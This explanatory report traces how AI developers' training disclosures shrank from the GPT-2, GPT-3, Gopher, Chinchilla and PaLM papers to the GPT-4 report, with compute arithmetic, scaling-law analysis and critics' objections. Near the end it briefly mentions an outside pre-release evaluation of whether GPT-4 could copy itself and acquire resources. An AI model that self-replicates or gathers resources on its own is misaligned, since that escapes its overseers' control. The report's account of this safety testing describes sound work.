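# How frontier AI reports came to disclose less about training, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

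## What training reports disclosed from GPT-2 to PaLM

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. Developers usually publish a document about a leading model when they release it. A technical report is the developer's own paper describing a model, usually published outside any journal. A model card is a short structured document that states what a model is, its intended uses and its limits. A system card is a release document, now often long, that mainly reports safety tests and safeguards. Any of these can include training disclosure, which is public information from the developer about the architecture, data, computing power and method it used to make the model.

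Leading AI developers now disclose much less about training than they once did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its data sources with the share of each, and the total computation used in training. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly withheld all three for their leading models. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models*, graded OpenAI's model reports and usage policies from 2018 to GPT-4 on nine dimensions. They found that OpenAI had become clearer about what its models could not do and how people might use them, but more opaque about how it developed them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), which also covers later models, describes an uneven record. GPT-3 and GPT-4 have research-style reports, while many of the other models have a patchwork of model pages, release notes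 and system cards.

This report measures the decline in disclosure against papers that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind (a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company) published between February 2019 and April 2022. These papers disclose a great deal about training, though less than their reputation suggests.

### What a training report can hold

All the models in these papers are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. The text enters as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture is the layout of the network, meaning the number of layers, their width (how many numbers represent one token as it moves through) and the number of attention heads, the components that relate a token to the ones before it. Readers need the exact layout to rebuild a model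 and at least the size to judge it, because size drives the cost of running the model and because a good score from a small model means something different from the same score from a model a hundred times larger.

A report can disclose the quantity of training data and its composition. The quantity is the number of tokens the model processed during training. The composition, or data mixture, is the list of training sources and each one's share of the training. Readers can use the mixture to investigate whether the training text included an exam the model passed, and which languages or kinds of writing were rare in it.

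Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each a single addition or multiplication. It is the closest thing the field has to a common measure for comparing models. If a new model beats an old one with the same compute, the developer has found a better method, but if it took ten times the compute, the developer may only have used more of it. Readers can also estimate the total from the type of chip, the number of chips and how long they ran, and estimates of energy use and cost start from the same details.

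The training recipe includes the rules for filtering text, the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many tokens the model reads before each adjustment). Whether a large run works at all depends on these settings, and a team that lacks them has to rediscover them by experiment. The last item is the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale. Loss measures how well a run met its own training objective, before any exam or product test.

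### GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the oldest paper in the series, discloses the least about training. It introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and three smaller versions. It gives the number of layers and the width for all four, the vocabulary size (50,257 possible tokens), the maximum input length (1,024 tokens) and the batch size. It also explains how the researchers built the training set, WebText. They collected every outbound link on Reddit that had received at least three "karma" points from users, extracted the text, and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages. This left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes.

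The main text of the GPT-2 paper does not give the training compute, the total number of tokens read, the running time or the number of chips. Radford and colleagues say they tuned each model's learning rate by hand, but they do not report the values. Readers cannot calculate the training compute from the sizes of the model and dataset, because the number of passes over the dataset is also missing. In the accompanying announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release the dataset (WebText), the training code or the full model's weights (the trained parameters). It released a subset of WebText three months later and released the weights in stages.

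OpenAI disclosed more about training in 2020 than it had in 2019, and its disclosure peaked with the GPT-3 paper. That paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives the architecture and main settings of eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads | Head size | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate (× 10^-4) |
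|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.5 million | 6.0 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.5 million | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 16 | 96 | 0.5 million | 2.5 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 24 | 128 | 1 million | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1 million | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 2 million | 1.2 |
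| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 40 | 128 | 2 million | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 3.2 million | 0.6 |

These numbers are complete enough to check against each other. In a standard transformer layer, the attention part has four matrices of width × width parameters, and the feed-forward part has two matrices of width × 4 × width. That makes 12 × width² per layer, or 173.9 billion for 96 layers of width 12,288. The table that turns each possible token into a row of 12,288 numbers adds 0.6 billion if GPT-3 uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The total is about 174.6 billion, which matches the parameter count in the paper's compute appendix. Two of the eight rows probably contain errors, because the number of heads times the head size should equal the width, and it doesn't for the XL and 13B models.

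Brown and colleagues are just as specific about quantities of data.

| Source | Share of training | Tokens read (share × 300 billion) | Tokens available | Passes, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 180 billion | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 66 billion | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 24 billion | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 24 billion | 55 billion | 0.43 |
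| Wikipedia | 3% | 9 billion | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from text it considered better, rather than in proportion to the size of each source, and accepted that the model would read some text several times. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training tokens, or 180 billion, so the model saw less than half of what was available there. The WebText2 figures are not quite consistent. A 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes over 19 billion tokens, but the printed figure is 2.9.

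In the appendices, Brown and colleagues explain how OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019 to 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as WebText and Wikipedia, from unfiltered web pages. They kept mostly high-scoring pages, plus a random selection of low-scoring ones so that the model would still see unusual text. They also removed near-duplicates, which shrank the data by about 10% on average. They report that a bug in the filter left some benchmark questions and passages in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much. For each benchmark, they list how much of the test overlapped with the training text and how the score changed on the clean part. Readers could therefore discount the results accordingly, which they can't do when a report gives no information about its data.

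The method section is equally detailed. It gives the optimiser's constants, the learning rate schedule, which rises over the first 375 million tokens and then falls to a tenth of its peak, and the gradual increase in batch size from 32,000 tokens. The paper also plots loss curves for all eight models. It discloses less about hardware. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided, but the paper omits how many it used and for how long.

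### Working out the compute

The total for training compute is in an appendix of its own, with the reasoning laid out column by column. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the rule of thumb that the whole field uses:

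training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, which is the result with the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. OpenAI used the same formula, so the agreement is not evidence that its figure is right. The formula leaves out one part of the attention calculation, which Brown and colleagues put at usually less than 10% of the total for the models in the appendix. Any reader can repeat the appendix's calculation for GPT-3. The appendix also lists totals, worked out in the same way, for the seven smaller GPT-3 models and nine models from other families.

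DeepMind's Gopher is a harder test of the rule because DeepMind counted computation differently. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained a model of 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP. Their appendix gives a total of 6.31 × 10^23, a quarter more, because it includes recomputation. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results during the forward pass through the network and calculated them again during the backward pass. Rae and colleagues estimate that this adds 33%. Without it, the total is 4.7 × 10^23, about 6% below the rule's result.

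A few months later, another DeepMind team used a third figure for Gopher's training compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, and attributed the change to a slightly more accurate calculation. The three totals for this run range from 5.0 to 6.3 × 10^23, and all are defensible. A compute figure reported without its method is therefore accurate to within perhaps a quarter, which is enough to compare models whose compute differs tenfold but too imprecise to rank models that used similar amounts.

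Gopher's report also has the hardware details that GPT-3's lacks. DeepMind ran 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Dividing the compute total by those 3.8 million chip-hours gives an average of about 46 trillion operations per second for each chip. Rae and colleagues also break down how the time was spent, including 51% on the main matrix multiplications, 17% on the recomputation, 8% on attention, and 9% on waiting and handing over between groups of chips. Readers can reproduce their emissions estimate of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide by multiplying 4,096 chips by 283 watts and 920 hours, adding 8% for the data centre's overheads, and multiplying by 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

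Gopher's report discloses more about its training data than GPT-3's in most respects. Rae and colleagues list the disk size, number of documents, number of tokens and sampling share for each of the six parts of the training set, MassiveText. Web pages from DeepMind's own crawl made up 48% of the text sampled for training, books 27%, news 10%, a public web dataset called C4 another 10%, computer code 3% and Wikipedia 2%. DeepMind trained the model on 300 billion of the 2.35 trillion tokens available, about an eighth. Rae and colleagues also describe how they chose the four largest shares. They kept the shares of code and Wikipedia fixed, tried seven combinations of the other four sources, and compared the results on four test sets.

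Rae and colleagues described their filters in enough detail for others to copy them. A web page had to contain between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". Thirteen numerical thresholds limited repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases. They chose simple rules because, they argued, a classifier that learns quality from Wikipedia or from pages popular on Reddit could filter out the dialects of people who write differently. OpenAI had trained such a classifier for GPT-3. The two teams could disagree publicly about whose language ends up in a model because each had described its filter.

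### What Chinchilla did with the numbers

By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles a model's size must halve the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, as the model sizes and token counts below show. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues collected these figures from other papers for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The last column is the ratio of the two.

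| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

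From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, size had tripled while the quantity of text had stayed close to 300 billion tokens. To find out whether this was wise, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best allocation in three ways. One was to train each size for several lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, vary the size within each, and look for the bottom of the resulting valley. The third was to fit a formula for the loss L in terms of the number of parameters N and of tokens D:

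L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the penalty for a finite model, and the last term is the penalty for finite training data. By this formula, Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its published numbers give a penalty of 0.05 for model size and 0.25 for training data, for a predicted loss of 1.99. A model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens has penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, and a predicted loss of 1.94, at nearly the same compute.

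All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. The best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. For a model of GPT-3's size, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the right amount of text was around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what OpenAI had used.

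DeepMind tested the claim by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, within about 2% of the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues assign to Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser and adjusted the data shares a little, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. But the optimiser is unlikely to explain a gap of that size in favour of a model a quarter as large.

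DeepMind owned Gopher and could have discovered the scaling rule in private, from its own 400 models, but two parts of its argument depended on other developers' disclosures. It could claim that the whole field was training models that were too large only because rivals had published their models' sizes and token counts. It could also refute Kaplan and colleagues because OpenAI had published its rule and its method. DeepMind tested both rules at 10^21 FLOP, where OpenAI's called for a model of 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's for one of 2.9 billion, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues could also tell from the published method that the error probably arose because OpenAI had used one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, whatever their length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

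Researchers outside DeepMind then tested its result. In *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a team at the chip company Cerebras trained models on the Pile, a public dataset, and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to optimal there too. To compare how much loss rose when models departed from that ratio, the team had to estimate values from a plot in the Chinchilla paper. This was a small inconvenience at the time, but it shows that even a relatively open report left out some data.

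*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model for millions of users also pays for every answer, so a smaller model trained for longer can cost less overall. The ratio is therefore a poor way to guess a model's size when its developer has withheld it.

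Google's PaLM report, by Chowdhery and colleagues, appeared in April 2022, a month after the Chinchilla paper and too late for PaLM's training to use its findings. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter, which fits the old pattern. The rule puts its compute at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. The report gives the full architecture of three model sizes, the number of chips (6,144 of Google's TPU v4) and the share of each of six kinds of data. Half of the training text was social media conversations, just over a quarter was web pages, and the rest was books, code, Wikipedia and news. Google had an obvious commercial interest in language models, but it still published these details about the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that anyone had described so fully.

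### What the developers kept back

Reports from this period were not fully open, and the largest gap was in the data. Mixture tables named categories of data, but could leave out what each category contained and where it came from. Books1 and Books2 supplied about 16% of GPT-3's training data, or some 48 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues identify them only as "internet-based books corpora" and do not list the titles, name the source or mention permission. This omission mattered once authors began to sue developers over book data. Gopher's report gives the number of books (4 million) and their dates (1500 to 2008), but not where DeepMind got them.

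Developers mostly kept the datasets themselves private. Rae and colleagues attached a datasheet to their paper, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and contents. They answered "No" when asked whether DeepMind would distribute MassiveText to third parties and whether the software that cleaned the text was available. A reader could follow the filtering rules to build a similar dataset, but could not search the training set for a benchmark question or a private person's address. OpenAI also kept WebText private, apart from the subset, and did not publish GPT-3's corpus.

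OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model as an online service. The model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla both list DeepMind researchers as the primary users and state that DeepMind will not make the model public. Google did not release PaLM. Outsiders could examine these models only if the developer gave them access. For a few years, it was normal for a company to reveal nearly everything about how it had made a model and still keep the model to itself.

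Gopher's model card dates the model to December 2020, but the paper came out in December 2021, so DeepMind had the use of its results for a year before anyone else could read them. Delayed disclosure still serves the scientific record, but it disadvantages the developer much less than disclosure at release and is less useful to people who have to decide now how to treat a new model.

None of the five reports therefore made strict reproduction possible. It would have required the documents, the code and a comparable budget, and even the developers trained each large model only once, according to the model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla. Readers could still use the reports to recompute totals, spot misprints, discount results from contaminated tests, and argue that competitors' models were too large for the compute used to train them. The table lists the contents of the five reports item by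 item.

| Item | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | Chinchilla (2022) | PaLM (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion | 540 billion |
| Architecture | Layers and width | Full table | Full table | Full table | Full table |
| Tokens read in training | Not in main text | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 780 billion |
| Data mixture | One source, described | Five sources with shares; two book sets unnamed | Six sources with shares | Six sources with shares | Six sources with shares |
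| Training compute (FLOP) | Not in main text | 3.14 × 10^23 | 6.31 × 10^23, with recomputation | Same budget as Gopher, given as 5.76 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 by the rule |
| Hardware | Not in main text | V100; no chip count | 4,096 TPUv3 for 920 hours | TPUv3 and TPUv4 | 6,144 TPU v4 |
| Learning rate | Tuned by hand; no values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Perplexity plotted by model size | Curves plotted | Perplexity on public test sets | Plots and a fitted formula | Sudden rises in loss described |
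| Dataset released | Subset only | No | No | No | No |
| Weights released | In stages | No | No | No | No |

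## The GPT-4 report and its reasons for withholding

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, eleven months after Google published the PaLM report. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to nearly 100 pages but omits the parameter count, the token count and the compute total. One sentence near the beginning lists what OpenAI withheld: the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset, the training method, "or similar". The words "or similar" leave the list open to any other training detail. The report gives two reasons for withholding this information, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but does not rank them or explain how they apply to any item on the list.

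### What OpenAI still disclosed

OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 is a transformer that accepts images as well as text. It trained the model to predict the next token, using public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from providers it did not name. The vast majority of the pretraining data ends in September 2021. In the system card appended to the report, OpenAI added that most of the data is in English and that it had used classifiers and a word list to remove some erotic text.

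The few datasets that OpenAI named are benchmarks, which it had to mention because training on them affects test scores. It added the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, to the pretraining data. It also found that it had accidentally included parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, in the training set, so it left BIG-bench out of its results.

OpenAI disclosed more about post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Human trainers wrote example answers for GPT-4 to imitate and ranked its outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. On some prompts, GPT-4 itself graded the answers against a written rubric, which supplied an extra reward. Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before and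 74.0% after. OpenAI did not disclose how much human labour or computation this stage took.

OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, but its chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, not in absolute amounts. The outside paper *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart and published scaling results to suggest a base model of about 1.1 trillion parameters, assuming that GPT-4 uses only part of its network for each token.

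| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Full table | A transformer that accepts text and images |
| Tokens read in training | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Data mixture | Five sources with shares | "Publicly available" and licensed data, no shares |
| Filtering | Quality classifier and removal of duplicates | Removal of some erotic text |
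| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, no count | Microsoft Azure, no chip type or count |
| Overlap between tests and training data | Figures for each benchmark | Figures for each exam and benchmark |

The credits run to several pages and name people whose work OpenAI would not describe. They include the leads for architecture, for the supercomputer, and for finding and processing the data, as well as a group for "training run babysitting".

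### From the Charter to ChatGPT

OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", though it was publishing most of its research at the time. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The passage does not give commercial competition as a reason to publish less. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI feared that competition would become a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly autonomous, broadly superhuman AI before it did.

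OpenAI quoted its forecast in February 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 model. It was worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI still stated GPT-2's size and explained how it had collected the data. In 2023, it released GPT-4 commercially but withheld these details.

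The staged release began with a version of 117 million parameters. Versions with 345 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed between May and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size and how soon others were likely to build an equivalent. In August, OpenAI warned that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the largest model.

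When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. However, people in a Cornell survey had rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. Nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to, so it is unclear whether the original worry was excessive. But OpenAI had said what would change its mind about withholding GPT-2 and published what it found, whereas it set no such conditions for ending the omissions in the GPT-4 report.

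OpenAI had already stopped publishing a full paper with each leading model before GPT-4. It launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "early demo" and "very much a research release". Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-3.5, the model behind it, came with a full research paper. GPT-3.5 is the main point of comparison in the GPT-4 report, yet OpenAI's reference for ChatGPT is a blog post, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 have papers. OpenAI had described its method of training on human feedback in an earlier paper, so readers knew roughly how it had shaped ChatGPT's behaviour, but they had no equivalent of GPT-3's tables for GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also announced that it was leaving out such details and defended the decision.

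### Sutskever ranks the reasons

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the fullest defence in an interview with the technology news site The Verge the day after the launch. James Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever called both reasons self-evident but put competition first. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He saw the secrecy as a sign that the field was maturing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", he said, but he expected that to change. He thought it would at some point be easy to do great harm with these models, and that it would then make sense not to disclose them.

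Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach after its founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever answered. He argued that anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful should see that open-sourcing it is a bad idea, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This answer addresses open-sourcing a model, which means letting anyone download and run it, rather than publishing details about how it was made. OpenAI had not open-sourced GPT-3 either, but had still published its size, data mixture and compute. Someone who wants to write phishing emails gains a great deal from a downloadable model but almost nothing from knowing its parameter count. The safety reason therefore covers a parameter count only if such details would help another developer build a comparable model, and that developer were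 then careless with it or gave it away.

The GPT-4 report includes material that could support such an argument, although OpenAI does not connect it to the withholding. In the system card, OpenAI says it is concerned about "racing dynamics", in which competition lowers safety standards and speeds up development, and gives this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that a further delay of six months and a quieter launch than GPT-3's would slow it. OpenAI's examples of the choices it asked about include timing, communication and commercialisation, but not the publication of technical details.

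If slowing rivals is itself a safety measure, outsiders cannot easily separate the two reasons, because a company protecting its lead would withhold the same facts as one trying to slow a race. Sutskever's ranking of them is therefore more informative than the omissions themselves, especially since he had little to gain by playing down the more public-spirited one. He made a similar argument at Stanford University the following month. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he grants that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, but argues that open-sourcing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible. He describes the capability of current models as "not that high", so by his account the safety case was mainly about future models.

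OpenAI's leaders did not all keep this view. In a Reddit Q&A in early 2025, Altman favoured publishing more research and said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

### The researchers' objections

Most early reactions to the secrecy were negative. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, told Vice in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the emissions from training or the hours worked by human evaluators and annotators. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought it misleading to call the document a technical report when it had no technical details.

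Withholding the training data also made it harder to evaluate other people's research on GPT-4. When a later paper claimed that the model had attained "a form of general intelligence", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that nobody could seriously test the claim without access to the training data. A model might reason its way to an answer or reproduce one from its training data, and it is often impossible to tell which from the output alone.

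The GPT-3 paper had not made strict replication possible either, but in 2023 readers lost the ability to check a developer's arithmetic and to compare one training run with another. Luccioni's point about emissions is an example. Readers could recompute DeepMind's carbon estimate for Gopher, but for GPT-4 they had no estimate and no data from which to make one.

Sutskever told Vincent that there was merit in the idea that more people studying the models would help to develop safeguards, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access to its systems for that reason. This access answers part of the objection, because researchers can test how a running model behaves, but they can't find out what data it was trained on.

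#### Test questions in the training data

That gap matters most for exam results, which OpenAI had put at the front of its report, such as GPT-4's score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. If a model has seen the questions during training, a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI checked for this problem, called contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, took three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training text. It then rescored the exam without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

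OpenAI listed several weaknesses in its check for test questions in the training data. The check could miss a question whose wording differed slightly, or flag a clean one because of a chance match. It also ignored the answers, and OpenAI did not run it on the post-training data, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the check "superficial and sloppy". In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they pointed out that it would miss a question in which someone had changed only the names and numbers. Their best evidence came from Codeforces, which runs programming contests and dates its problems. Horace He, a programmer, had found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly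 solved easy ones from before September 5 but failed on every one from after September 12, which fits the cutoff for most of its training data. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some problems, but it doesn't invalidate the scores in the report. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, OpenAI had used recent Codeforces problems for its own test, on which GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile. The bar exam was probably also new. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat their experiment on the other tests because they had no clean way to sort the questions by date.

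The law school admission test shows the difficulty of correcting for exam questions that GPT-4 may have seen in training. GPT-4 scored 163 on the whole exam and 167 after OpenAI's method removed 39% of the questions. The higher score offers only limited reassurance because, as The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* objected, no human has ever taken the shortened exam, and the removed questions may have been the hardest.

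Disclosing as much as OpenAI had for GPT-3 would not have settled these disputes, because a table of data sources does not show whether a particular exam question is in the training set. To find out, outsiders would need to search the data or have someone they trust search it. OpenAI had not allowed this for GPT-3 either, but outsiders at least knew which sources its training data came from.

#### Bias that nobody outside can examine

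Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping company Nomic, responded on the day of the launch with a Twitter thread, *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). He argued that training data determines what a model produces, so people need to know the data's biases to decide where not to use the model. In his interview with Vincent, he compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. A buyer who knows this can avoid using the car in snow.

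Outsiders had used OpenAI's description of WebText, GPT-2's training set, to build a copy. Schmidt's company had mapped that copy the week before, and he reported that it was easy to find awful material in it. The GPT-4 report gave no description that would let outsiders rebuild GPT-4's training set.

OpenAI's answer, in effect, was to measure and correct the model's behaviour. It reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and that more than 50 outside experts had tried to provoke harmful answers. Schmidt summarised this position as "trust us and fine-tuning will fix it all". The measurements are evidence about the harms that OpenAI tested, but they help less with biases that no tester has thought of. Knowing what was in the training data would suggest where to look for those.

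Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reached much the same view in a later, calmer assessment, *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*. They collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries, with a particular focus on medical uses. They praised the system card and the extensive testing, and accepted that competition might justify some of the secrecy, but concluded that the extent of GPT-4's biases was unclear without the training data. They also asked for the backgrounds of the people who ranked its answers and the instructions those people followed, since both influence which answers the model learns to give.

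#### Doubts about the motives

Several critics thought that safety was a pretext. Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, called it a "cop-out" in Fast Company Middle East and attributed the decision entirely to competition. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote that others with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and that the company was "just protecting their place in the market", Vice reported. Sutskever had himself put competition first. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business had every right to protect its work, but thought OpenAI was setting a bad precedent.

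Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid legal liability, a motive it had not mentioned. Artists were suing Stability AI over its image generator, and because its training set was public, they could check whether it included their pictures. Authors could not check a secret dataset for their work. When Vincent raised legal liability, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence does not show that it did, but it leaves open legal liability as a third reason for withholding, one that would apply to the dataset and not to the parameter count.

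### The promise to third parties

Jess Whittlestone, the head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons for withholding information were good, but that individual companies should not be making such choices and independent bodies should do more of the scrutiny.

Just after the sentence on withholding, OpenAI wrote that it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It did not name the advisers, set a date, or commit to publishing or following their advice.

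Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. According to OpenAI, the centre worked with several early versions but not the final one, and could not train them further. Its task was to find out what GPT-4 could do, and OpenAI does not mention telling it the model's size, training data or training compute.

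Fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI still had not disclosed these details. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard on GPT-4 by a Stanford University research centre, gives the model zero for disclosing the size and sources of its data, the training compute, the amount of hardware and the length of development. As evidence for each score, the assessors quoted OpenAI's original statement that it was withholding such details. They also found no sign that OpenAI had let any outside body search the training data or inspect it directly.

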